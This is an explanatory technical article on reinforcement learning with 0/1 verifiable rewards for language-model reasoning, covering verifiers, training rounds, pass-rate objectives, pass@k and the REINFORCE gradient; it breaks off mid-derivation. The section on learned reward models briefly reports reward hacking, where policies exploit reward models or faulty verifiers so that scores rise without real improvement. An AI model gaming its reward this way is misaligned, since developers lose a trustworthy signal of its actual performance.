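# Reinforcement learning with 0/1 verifiable rewards for language-model reasoning: the pass-rate objective and the REINFORCE gradient

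## The model, the verifier and one round of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and the training algorithm changes the model to make the correct attempts more likely. The model doesn't need worked solutions to imitate. Since late 2024, developers have used RLVR to build reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, especially in mathematics and programming.

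If we treat a whole attempt as a single choice, the average reward on a problem is its pass rate, the probability that an attempt is correct, and a 1992 formula called REINFORCE gives the direction in which to change the model to raise that rate. It is less obvious whether we should treat an attempt this way, because the model makes thousands of small choices before reaching an answer.

### From one token to a whole trace

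A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the extended text, and the process repeats until the software draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The model's parameters, written $\theta$, are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities.

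Call the problem the prompt, $x$, and everything the model writes in reply the trace, $y$, with the reasoning and the final answer together. (Research papers also use "rollout", "response" and "completion" for a trace.) The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens, including the end token. Each factor is the probability of a token given all the text before it, so the formula does not assume that tokens are independent. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over traces.

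In a toy example, the prompt is "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" and the model's replies have two steps, each counted as one token. The first step is either "3 × 4 = 12", which is right, or "2 + 3 = 5", which gets the order of operations wrong. The model picks each half the time. The second step is the final answer. After "3 × 4 = 12", the model answers 14 with probability 0.6 and otherwise multiplies by 2 instead of adding it and answers 24. After "2 + 3 = 5", it answers 20 with probability 0.8 and otherwise answers 14, which does not follow from the first step.

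| First step | Final answer | Probability of the trace | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 14 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 × 4 = 12 | 24 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 14 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 20 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 |

Real traces are far longer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a fully open model, gives an average length of more than 10,000 tokens for its reasoning models' traces during training. If every token in such a trace had probability 0.9, the whole trace would have probability of about $10^{-458}$. Software therefore works with the trace's log-probability, which is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities and stays a manageable number. Nobody can write out a table like the one above for a real model, so training has to rely on samples.

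The expectation of a random quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its variance is the expected squared distance from that average, which measures how widely individual samples scatter. The gradient of a function of $\theta$ is the vector of its rates of change with respect to each parameter. A small step in the direction of the gradient increases the function more than an equally small step in any other direction.

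### What the verifier does

A verifier is a fixed rule or program that checks the result of a trace and returns 1 or 0. Its other inputs depend on the task.

To check an answer to a mathematical question, the verifier needs the correct answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The model puts its final answer in a box with a typesetting command, and a text search extracts the contents. The verifier compares them with the stored answer, 77, and returns 1 if they match. The extracted answer is usually cleaned up before the comparison, because 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number but different strings of characters. The mathematics verifier in *Olmo 3* normalises the answer and then compares it with the reference using SymPy, a software library for algebra. The working above the box does not affect the result,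 so in the toy case both traces that end in 14 earn a 1, including the one that began by adding 2 and 3.

For a programming task, the verifier runs the code against tests. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. The verifier doesn't need a reference program, and many different programs can pass. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives a reward of 1 only if the code passes every test. The Olmo team also experimented with rewarding the share of tests passed. That may help with hard problems, where a complete pass is rare, but the average reward is then the average share of tests passed, not the probability of a correct solution.

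In the third case the model writes a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Lean's kernel, a small trusted core, checks every step of a proof. Someone fixes the statement in advance (here it could be `2 + 3 * 4 = 14`), the model supplies the proof, and the verifier returns 1 if the kernel accepts it. The verifier also has to reject any proof that contains `sorry`, a placeholder that lets unfinished work through with only a warning. Of the three cases, only this one requires the reasoning itself to be valid, at least the part written in Lean. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that the kernel certifies only the formal statement, which may not capture the problem its author intended.

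Sometimes a trace has no answer to extract. The model may have reached the length limit in the middle of a calculation, or left out the box. Under the 0/1 convention the trace then gets 0, exactly like a wrong answer. Some developers have preferred a harsher rule:

- *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier report from the Allen Institute, pays 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but imposes a penalty of 10 on any trace that stops without an end token.
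- *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, describes a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 with an answer reward of 2 for a full match, −1.5 for a partial mismatch and −2 for an answer that is missing or unreadable. A separate reward for format adds or subtracts 1.

Rules that penalize a missing answer more than a wrong one encourage the model to give some answer, even a bad one. They also break the link between average reward and pass rate, which holds only when all failures receive the same reward.

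The verifier can also fail. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used mathematics checkers on correct answers written in altered but equivalent notation, and counted outright rejections separately from cases in which the checker crashed, timed out or could not parse its input. One of the four returned no verdict on about an eighth of the answers. The training program still needs a reward for such an answer, and if it assigns 0, it marks a correct trace as wrong.

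### The alternative: a learned reward model

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer to check. Developers have traditionally used reinforcement learning from human feedback for these requests. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score, which then serves as the reward. This score can cover clarity or helpfulness, which unit tests cannot, but it only approximates what people like. Training pushes the policy towards replies that the reward model overrates, so the score rises without the quality improving. This is usually called reward hacking.

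A program also has practical advantages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, notes that a program returns the same score every time for the same answer, takes almost no compute to run, and lets one work out in advance what it will push the model towards.

Besides being less convenient than a verifier for reasoning tasks, a reward model can be exploited by the policy it trains. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used no reward models for its reasoning tasks because policies had exploited them in large training runs. It trained one for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of replies judged by another language model, but used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage because longer use led to reward hacking. *Tulu 3* trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, once with the verifier's reward alone and once with a reward model's score added to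 it, and the verifier alone did better. That result comes from a single dataset, however, and a policy can also learn to exploit a faulty verifier.

Current practice uses both kinds of reward. *Olmo 3* uses 0/1 checks for mathematics and for instructions with checkable constraints. For general chat, it uses a language model as a judge that gives scores between 0 and 1. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces the traditional reward model with a language model that grades replies against a written rubric.

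### One round of training

A round starts with a batch of prompts from the training set. *DeepSeek-R1* uses 32 prompts per step, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the report on a later open model from Nvidia, uses 128 in its early stages. The current model samples a group of traces for each prompt. Both use groups of 16, which makes 512 traces per step for *DeepSeek-R1* and 2,048 for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*.

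Sampling normally uses temperature 1. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. The traces therefore come from the policy itself, as the mathematics assumes.

Next the verifier marks every trace. Suppose the four traces in the group for "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" end with the answers 20, 14, 20 and 24, so their marks are 0, 1, 0 and 0. For each trace, the training software computes the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that would make the trace more likely. It multiplies each gradient by a weight that depends on the mark, adds up the results over the whole batch and moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction of the sum. In the simplest scheme the weight is the mark itself, so only the second trace contributes, and the model becomes slightly more likely to write it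 again. Since the probabilities of all traces add up to 1, others must become less likely. Most current methods first subtract the group's average mark from each mark. This gives the three wrong traces negative weights, so their gradients also contribute to the update, in the directions that make those traces less likely.

After the update, the software discards the traces, and the changed model writes new ones in the next round. In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, the examples stay the same throughout. As the model improves at a problem, it produces more correct traces for it, but if it never solves the problem, there is nothing to reinforce. Though the traces are new each round, a training run may go over the same few prompts hundreds or thousands of times, according to Lambert.

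Most of the computing goes into writing the traces. For its 32-billion-parameter model, the Olmo team assigned 20 machines to sampling and 8 to the updates, and the 8 still spent three quarters of their time waiting for data. Sampling takes this much computing because the traces can be long. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a limit of 48,000 tokens per trace at the start of training and 64,000 later. Sampling therefore usually runs on separate software built for speed, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists the repeated transfer of updated parameters to that software as one of the system's main components.

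Sampling a batch of traces takes a lot of compute, which is a reason to make more than one update from it. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 8,192 traces at a time and split them into 16 portions with one update each, so every update after the first used traces from a slightly outdated model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* makes a single update and then samples again, and reports that this is more stable. This also keeps training closest to the theory, which assumes that the traces come from the policy being updated.

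### From REINFORCE to RLVR

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE with small neural networks in mind, ones whose units switch on and off at random. The name stands for the form of the update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". In today's terms, the update is the product of a step size, the reward minus a baseline, and the gradient of the log-probability of what the network did. Williams shows that an older learning rule for rewards of 0 and 1 is a special case of REINFORCE. He also treats a network that acts for several time steps and receives one reward at the end, as a language model does when it writes a trace and is then graded.

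The idea of training language models on correct answers came well before its current name. Lambert traces it through STaR (2022) and TRICE (2023), which used known answers to improve a model's written reasoning, and then VinePPO, which applied binary rewards to mathematics problems. *Tulu 3* introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024, for training on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction-following. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The final name is more accurate because tests can verify a program even when there is no single correct answer.

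*DeepSeek-R1* made the approach famous in January 2025. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained from a base model, without worked examples of reasoning, using two equally weighted rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its test cases, and the format reward on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. During training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The sum of the two rewards is not a 0/1 reward, and only the accuracy part corresponds to a pass rate.

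By 2026 the recipe had become simpler in some respects. In Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, rewards come from checking each trace against a known correct answer. The instruction-following stage uses requirements that a program can test, such as a reply of under 200 words, and a trace that reaches the maximum length before it is finished gets zero, whereas *Tulu 3* had imposed a penalty of 10. Nvidia's team also dropped the penalty that the earlier reports had applied when the policy drifted away from a reference model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* notes that without this penalty, and with only one update per batch, the training objective reduces to the REINFORCE of 1992, apart from the way it rescales the rewards within each group and averages over tokens.

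## The whole trace as one choice, and its expected reward as a pass rate

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees the reward for that action but not the rewards the others would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, and researchers call the actions arms. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees information, called the context, that affects the reward for each action. For example, a news site might choose a headline for each visitor and record whether the visitor clicks.

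RLVR fits this description if we count a complete trace as one action. The prompt is the context, the model chooses a trace by sampling it, and the verifier's mark is the reward. The episode then ends, and the trace doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The mark gives no direct information about traces the model didn't sample.

Machine translation researchers took this view years before there were reasoning models. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016) applied it to older translation systems, and Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) extended it to neural networks in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. In each round, their system receives a French sentence, samples one English translation and gets a score for that translation alone. They hoped ordinary users could supply the scores,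 since judging a translation is easier than writing one, but their experiments simulated the feedback. The method improved a model trained on other text by 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks, where BLEU measures overlap with a human translation.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of treating the whole reply as one action to large language models trained on human preferences. Standard practice at the time was to treat each token as an action. They argued that this was unnecessary because the reward arrives only when the reply is complete.

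### The same problem, token by token

The usual framework for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which allows for many decisions in a row. At each step the learner observes a state and picks an action, and these two determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, match the parts of this framework to text generation. Their mapping and the bandit's compare as follows:

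| | Whole trace as one action | One token per action |
|---|---|---|
| State or context | The prompt | The prompt and all tokens so far |
| Action | The complete trace | The next token |
| What follows | Nothing | The same text with the token appended |
| Reward | The verifier's mark | 0 until the last token, then the verifier's mark |
| Decisions per trace | 1 | $T$ |

In text generation, the software just appends the chosen token, so each state and action lead to exactly one next state, unlike in a board game, where the next state also depends on the opponent. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that all the randomness is therefore in the policy.

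This is why the two descriptions have the same objective. Write $s_t$ for the state before token $t$, $P$ for the transition probability and $r_t$ for the reward after token $t$. The probability of going through a particular sequence of states and tokens is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, y_t) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot 1 = \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

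which is the probability of the trace. The rewards along the way add up to $0 + \dots + 0 + R(x, y)$, where $R(x, y)$ is the verifier's mark. Both descriptions give every trace the same probability and the same total reward, so they also agree on the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(x, y)$.

Take a problem that a model can approach by method A or method B. In the first step it picks A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75. The second step carries the method out, and succeeds with probability 0.8 after A but only 0.2 after B. The model thus prefers the worse method. There are four possible traces:

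| Method | Second step | Probability of the trace | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 1 |
| A | Fails | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0 |
| B | Succeeds | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 1 |
| B | Fails | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 | 0 |

On the bandit view, the expected reward is the total probability of the two traces that earn a 1, which is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. On the token view, we work backwards from the end. The expected reward is 0.8 after the model chooses A and 0.2 after it chooses B, so before the first step it is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, which is also 0.35.

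The equality depends on leaving rewards undiscounted. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every step of delay, which keeps the total finite when a task never ends. Shen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 for language models because a trace always ends. With $\gamma$ = 0.999, a correct answer after 10,000 tokens would be worth only about 0.00005, and the objective would mostly reward short traces. Treating the trace as one choice also requires that the model write it alone. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *SeeUPO* that if a tool or a user replies between turns, the task has real state transitions and is no longer a single bandit choice.

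The two views share an objective but have led to different algorithms. Lambert gives proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the standard example of the token view. PPO trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished text, and uses the predictions to give each token its own weight. Lambert places RLOO and GRPO on the bandit side, and neither needs a second network to predict reward. RLOO compares each trace's reward with the mean reward of the other traces in its group. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each trace's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

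Ahmadian and colleagues compared the two approaches on summarizing posts and on a dialogue dataset. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge the results against reference replies. REINFORCE applied to whole replies won 70.7% of comparisons on summaries, and a token-level version won 70.4%. On dialogue, the win rates were 37.9% against 36.4% with one base model and 55.3% against 52.3% with another. PPO did worse in all three cases, with 67.6%, 29.2% and 32.0%.

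The differences between the first two methods are small, which suggests that modelling partial replies brought no benefit. PPO differs from REINFORCE in several other ways, so its larger deficit can't be attributed to the choice of action alone. The replies were also short. On dialogue, one base model's average reply length ranged from 16 to 104 tokens, depending on the training method, so these results are weak evidence about traces of 10,000 tokens.

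### Where RLVR differs from a textbook bandit

A textbook bandit has perhaps ten arms, and a typical algorithm starts by trying each of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 10,000, there are $10^{50{,}000}$ possible traces. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues against the bandit view because the number of possible replies is so large. A reply of $H$ tokens, each chosen from $A$ possibilities, can take $A^H$ forms, and a learner that gets only one score per reply has to try them all to be certain of finding the best. Rewards for individual tokens would let it find a good reply with far fewer attempts.

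The argument is sound, but it supports more informative rewards. If the verifier marks only the finished trace, calling each token an action adds no information, because all the intermediate rewards are 0. The argument also assumes the worst case, in which the learner has no information about a reply until it tries it. For a language model, the number of possible traces matters much less than the probability of sampling a correct one. At a pass rate of 0.35, it takes about three attempts on average to sample a correct trace, however many traces are possible.

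That probability comes from pretraining. Kreutzer and colleagues noted that neural translation needs a warm start. Ahmadian and colleagues observe that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, and they use this to explain why REINFORCE works for language models despite its reputation for failing with large numbers of actions. But Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, stress that no version of the algorithm can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

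Textbook bandit algorithms for a small number of arms usually keep a separate estimate for each arm, and pulling one arm changes only its own estimate. In a language model, the same parameters determine the probabilities of all traces for all prompts, so an update that makes one trace more likely also changes the probabilities of traces the model has never written. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reproduces this on a small scale with a bandit in which four shared parameters determine the probabilities of 48 responses to each prompt, so updates from different prompts interact. Sharing parameters allows a model to get better at problems outside the training set, but it also means that training on one prompt can lower the pass rate on another.

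In the usual contextual bandit, a context appears once and the learner gets one choice. A news site, for example, cannot show the same visitor sixteen headlines, each as if it were the first. With a stored prompt and an automatic verifier, a developer can sample and score many separate traces for the same prompt, and can return to it later in training. This makes it possible to compare traces for the same prompt, which both RLOO and GRPO rely on.

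The rewards also differ from a slot machine's, which are random, so that it takes many pulls to learn whether a machine is good. A verifier always gives the same trace the same reward, and the highest reward is 1, so a single 1 proves that the trace is an optimal action for that prompt, though a 0 rules out only that trace.

Much of bandit theory is about exploration, which means trying uncertain arms to learn how much reward they give. RLVR does not track this uncertainty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, ask why RLVR works without doing so. In their model, each arm stands for a type of completion and has its own success probability. The learner picks arms at random but increasingly favours those with the best record so far, and ignores how often it has tried each one.

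With few arms, a rule like this can settle on a bad arm and keep losing reward at a constant rate. Overman and Bayati prove that the loss is much smaller if there are many arms and enough of them are nearly optimal. With about $\sqrt{T}$ arms over $T$ rounds, the total loss compared with always choosing the best arm grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$. When the rule picks an arm other than its current favourite, that arm is usually good too. They suggest that a base model with a reasonable chance of writing a correct solution is in a similar position. They call this only a structural analogy, because their bandit has no contexts and their theorem does not cover GRPO.

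A single success in that model does not prove that an arm is optimal, because each arm is a whole type of solution. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also groups traces into a small number of "reasoning modes", such as standard solution paths, and treats each mode as an arm. This makes the number of arms manageable, but it can make the rewards random again. In the example above, arms A and B would succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.2. The language model uses B much more often, so B still accounts for 0.15 of the 0.35 pass rate, or 43% of all successes. A correct trace is therefore always good to repeat, though it may have used the worse method.

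### A minimal bandit learner

If RLVR is close to a contextual bandit, a very simple algorithm should already get most of the benefit. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* by removing as many components of the algorithm as they could, then restoring them one at a time. Their minimal baseline takes 32 prompts per round, samples one trace for each and weights it by its 0/1 reward, with no comparison to other traces. In bandit terms, the learner sees a batch of 32 contexts and pulls one arm for each. The baseline still keeps GRPO's limit on how far an update can move the policy and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

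They trained three small models, with half a billion to about one billion parameters, on the word problems of GSM8K and on MATH, which has harder problems on a range of mathematical topics. Traces could have up to 1,024 tokens. The next experiment sampled eight traces per prompt and computed GRPO's weights from them, but used only the first trace in the update. This separates the effect of the weights from that of having more data. A third experiment increased the number of traces per prompt to as many as 64 and used them all. The table gives the share of test problems that each model solved with one sampled answer.

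| Model and dataset | Before training | Minimal baseline | GRPO weights, one trace used | GRPO weights, 64 traces used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama, MATH | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, MATH | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

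On GSM8K, the minimal baseline alone achieves about 70% to 80% of the gain from 64 traces per prompt. On MATH, it achieves about a third of that gain for Qwen, nearly two thirds for Llama and none for OLMo. GRPO's weights add at most 0.10.

With eight traces per prompt, increasing the batch from 32 to 128 prompts changed the test results by only −0.02 to +0.05. With a fixed budget of 256 traces per round, eight traces for each of 32 prompts scored 0.01 to 0.16 higher than one trace for each of 256. It therefore helps to try the same prompt several times, which an ordinary contextual bandit does not allow.

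Some of the GSM8K gains are probably less impressive than they look. GSM8K is the easier dataset, yet all three models start at or near zero on it while solving 9% to 22% of the MATH problems. Most likely, their answers were in a form that the checker did not accept, and training quickly corrected this. The OLMo result on MATH is harder to explain. The baseline made no difference, even though the model already solved a quarter of the training problems and so had plenty of correct traces to learn from. Xie and colleagues don't explain this result, and argue that researchers should study such cases instead of adding more refinements to the algorithm. Their models are very small by current standards, and their traces are about a tenth as long as those of recent reasoning models.

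### The pass rate as an objective

The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1, because $1 \cdot \Pr(1) + 0 \cdot \Pr(0) = \Pr(1)$. Let $C(x)$ be the set of traces that the verifier accepts for prompt $x$. The expected reward for that prompt is then

$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y) = \sum_{y \in C(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The traces outside $C(x)$ drop out of the sum because their reward is 0, and the rest count with weight 1. What remains is the summed probability of all correct traces, which is the pass rate. Training uses many prompts, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that is normally just the training set, so the full objective is the average

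$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[p_\theta(x)\right].$$

Which two reward values are used makes little difference, as long as correct traces get the higher one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from rewards of −1 and +1. The expected reward is then $2p_\theta(x) - 1$, which increases with the pass rate.

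The pass rate depends on both the model and how people use it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, define it only after fixing the prompting, the sampling method and any hard limits. For instance, a tighter length limit cuts off some traces that would have been correct, which lowers $p_\theta(x)$ even if the parameters stay the same.

$J$ is a plain average, so a rise of 0.01 in one prompt's pass rate counts the same whether it started at 0.02 or at 0.90. Within a prompt, only the total probability of the correct traces matters, not how the model divides it among them. $J$ covers only the training prompts, but developers care about new ones, and $J$ can rise without improving results on those. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. After the fifth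 epoch, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its success rate on separate test problems stayed at about 72%.

### Estimating a pass rate from a group

For a real model, one can only estimate the pass rate from samples. If $c$ of the $n$ traces in a group are correct, the estimate is $\hat p = c/n$. The traces are independent samples, so $c$ follows a binomial distribution. On average $\hat p$ equals the true pass rate, and its standard error, which is the typical size of the error, is

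$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the two-method problem, with $p$ = 0.35 and a group of 16, the standard error is 0.12. About 70% of such groups contain four to seven correct traces, which gives estimates from 0.25 to 0.44. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,300 traces for this one prompt.

The estimate can also take only a few values. As Chen, Zheng and colleagues point out, a group of eight can give only 0/8, 1/8 and so on up to 8/8. An estimate of 0 is the most ambiguous. If a group of 16 has no correct traces, the estimate is 0 and the formula gives a standard error of 0 too, as if the result were certain. Yet a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.17 produces such a group about 5% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.005 does so 92% of the time. We therefore can't tell from a group of failures whether the model never solves the problem or solves it once in 200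 attempts.

Averaging over a batch gives a much more precise estimate of $J$, but conceals how the pass rates differ between prompts. Suppose that a model always solves half of its training problems and never solves the other half. A second model solves every problem half the time. Both have $J$ = 0.5. The reward of a single trace for a random prompt also has the same variance in both cases, $J(1-J)$ = 0.25, but this variance has two parts:

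$$J(1-J) = \operatorname{Var}_x\left[p_\theta(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[p_\theta(x)\left(1 - p_\theta(x)\right)\right].$$

The first term measures differences between prompts, and the second measures differences between traces for the same prompt. All of the first model's variance is in the first term, so every group contains only successes or only failures, and a method that compares traces within a group finds no difference in reward. The second model's variance is all in the second term, and practically every group of 16 contains both successes and failures.

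Training tends to move prompts towards high pass rates. In the experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the share of training problems with at least seven correct traces out of eight rose from 16.0% at the start to 64.3% by the end. The average pass rate can therefore rise while the number of prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails shrinks.

### Several attempts: pass@k

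Sometimes one correct solution among several attempts is enough, for example when a programmer can run the tests on each of them. The measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independently sampled traces is correct. All $k$ fail with probability $(1 - p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k(x) = 1 - \left(1 - p_\theta(x)\right)^k.$$

For $k = 1$, this is the pass rate itself. In the two-method problem, it rises from 0.35 for one attempt to 0.58 for two, 0.82 for four and 0.97 for eight.

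*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used the measure for Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. On a set of 164 programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Three example problems in the paper have pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so difficulty varies widely even within this small set.

They also showed how to estimate pass@k properly. The obvious method is to put $\hat p$ into the formula, but this is biased. With $p$ = 0.35 and groups of four, it gives an average of 0.52 for pass@2, and the true value is 0.58. Their estimator uses $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct, with $n$ at least as large as $k$:

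$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all selections of $k$ samples that contain no correct sample. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six pairs exclude it, so the estimate for pass@2 is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$. The estimator gives the right value on average. For their results, they drew 200 samples per problem and computed pass@k for $k$ up to 100.

The best sampling temperature depended on $k$. For one of the smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right.

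Over a set of prompts, pass@k is the average of the per-prompt values, and $J$ does not determine it. Of the two models with $J$ = 0.5, the one that solves half of its problems every time has a pass@8 of 0.5, while the one that solves each problem half the time has a pass@8 of 0.996. $J$ and pass@k can also move in opposite directions. If training changes the pass rates on two prompts from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.0 and 0.1, the average pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but the average pass@8 falls from 0.996 to 0.78.

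Something like this happens in practice. On two sets of difficult mathematics problems, Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its model, training shifts probability between solution strategies that many prompts share. Once different strategies suit different prompts, every update that raises the average pass rate must lower the pass rate of some prompt. When pass rates fall on the hardest prompts, the base model overtakes the trained one at large $k$. The proof assumes that training can only reweight a fixed set of strategies.

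Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to wasted updates. If one trace in a group of eight is correct, the estimated pass rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already effectively 1. They argue that further training on such a prompt can't raise pass@256 but still narrows the range of solutions the model produces. This is right for most prompts, but they overstate it by extending it to any prompt that can produce a success in eight attempts. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.005 yields at least one success in a group of eight about 4% of the time, yet its pass@256 is only 0.72 and still has considerable room to improve.

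## Deriving the gradient when the samples depend on the parameters

Gradient ascent on the pass rate requires its gradient, which can't be computed the way gradients are in supervised learning. There, people supply the examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to increase $\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$. The examples stay fixed as $\theta$ changes, so the software can differentiate each term and add the results. In RLVR, changing $\theta$ also changes which traces the model is likely to write.

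In the earlier two-method problem, the model picks method A with probability 0.25 and has a pass rate of 0.35. If it picks B and succeeds, the reward is 1. Changing a parameter slightly doesn't change that reward, because the trace has already been sampled and the verifier is a fixed program that doesn't depend on $\theta$. The derivative of the reward is therefore 0. The same is true for every other sampled trace, so the average of the derivatives is 0 however many traces we sample. But the pass rate does depend on $\theta$, because $\theta$ affects how often the model picks A, and picking A more often would raise the pass rate.

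Differentiating through the random draw doesn't help either. To choose a method, the software can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and pick A if the number is below 0.25. Suppose we raise the threshold to 0.26. The choice changes only if the number fell between 0.25 and 0.26. For any other number, the trace and its reward stay the same, so the derivative is 0. The change affects the average reward only through the few cases in which the reward jumps, and the derivative doesn't include those jumps. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) state in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that this approach, called the pathwise derivative, works only if the result is a continuous function of the parameters for every value of the random number, which excludes step functions.

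### Data that react to the parameters

The difficulty is not specific to language models. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, contrast two problems. Leaving out a term they include for constraints, and writing $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss on a data point $z$, the problems are

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_\theta}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

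In the first, the data come from a fixed distribution $Q$. In the second, the distribution $Q_\theta$ itself depends on the parameters.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the second problem to machine learning, in the case where predictions influence the outcomes they predict. If a bank's model rates a customer as high risk, the bank may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Other customers may rearrange their finances to get a better rating. Either way, the data the bank collects after it starts using the model differ from the data it trained the model on.

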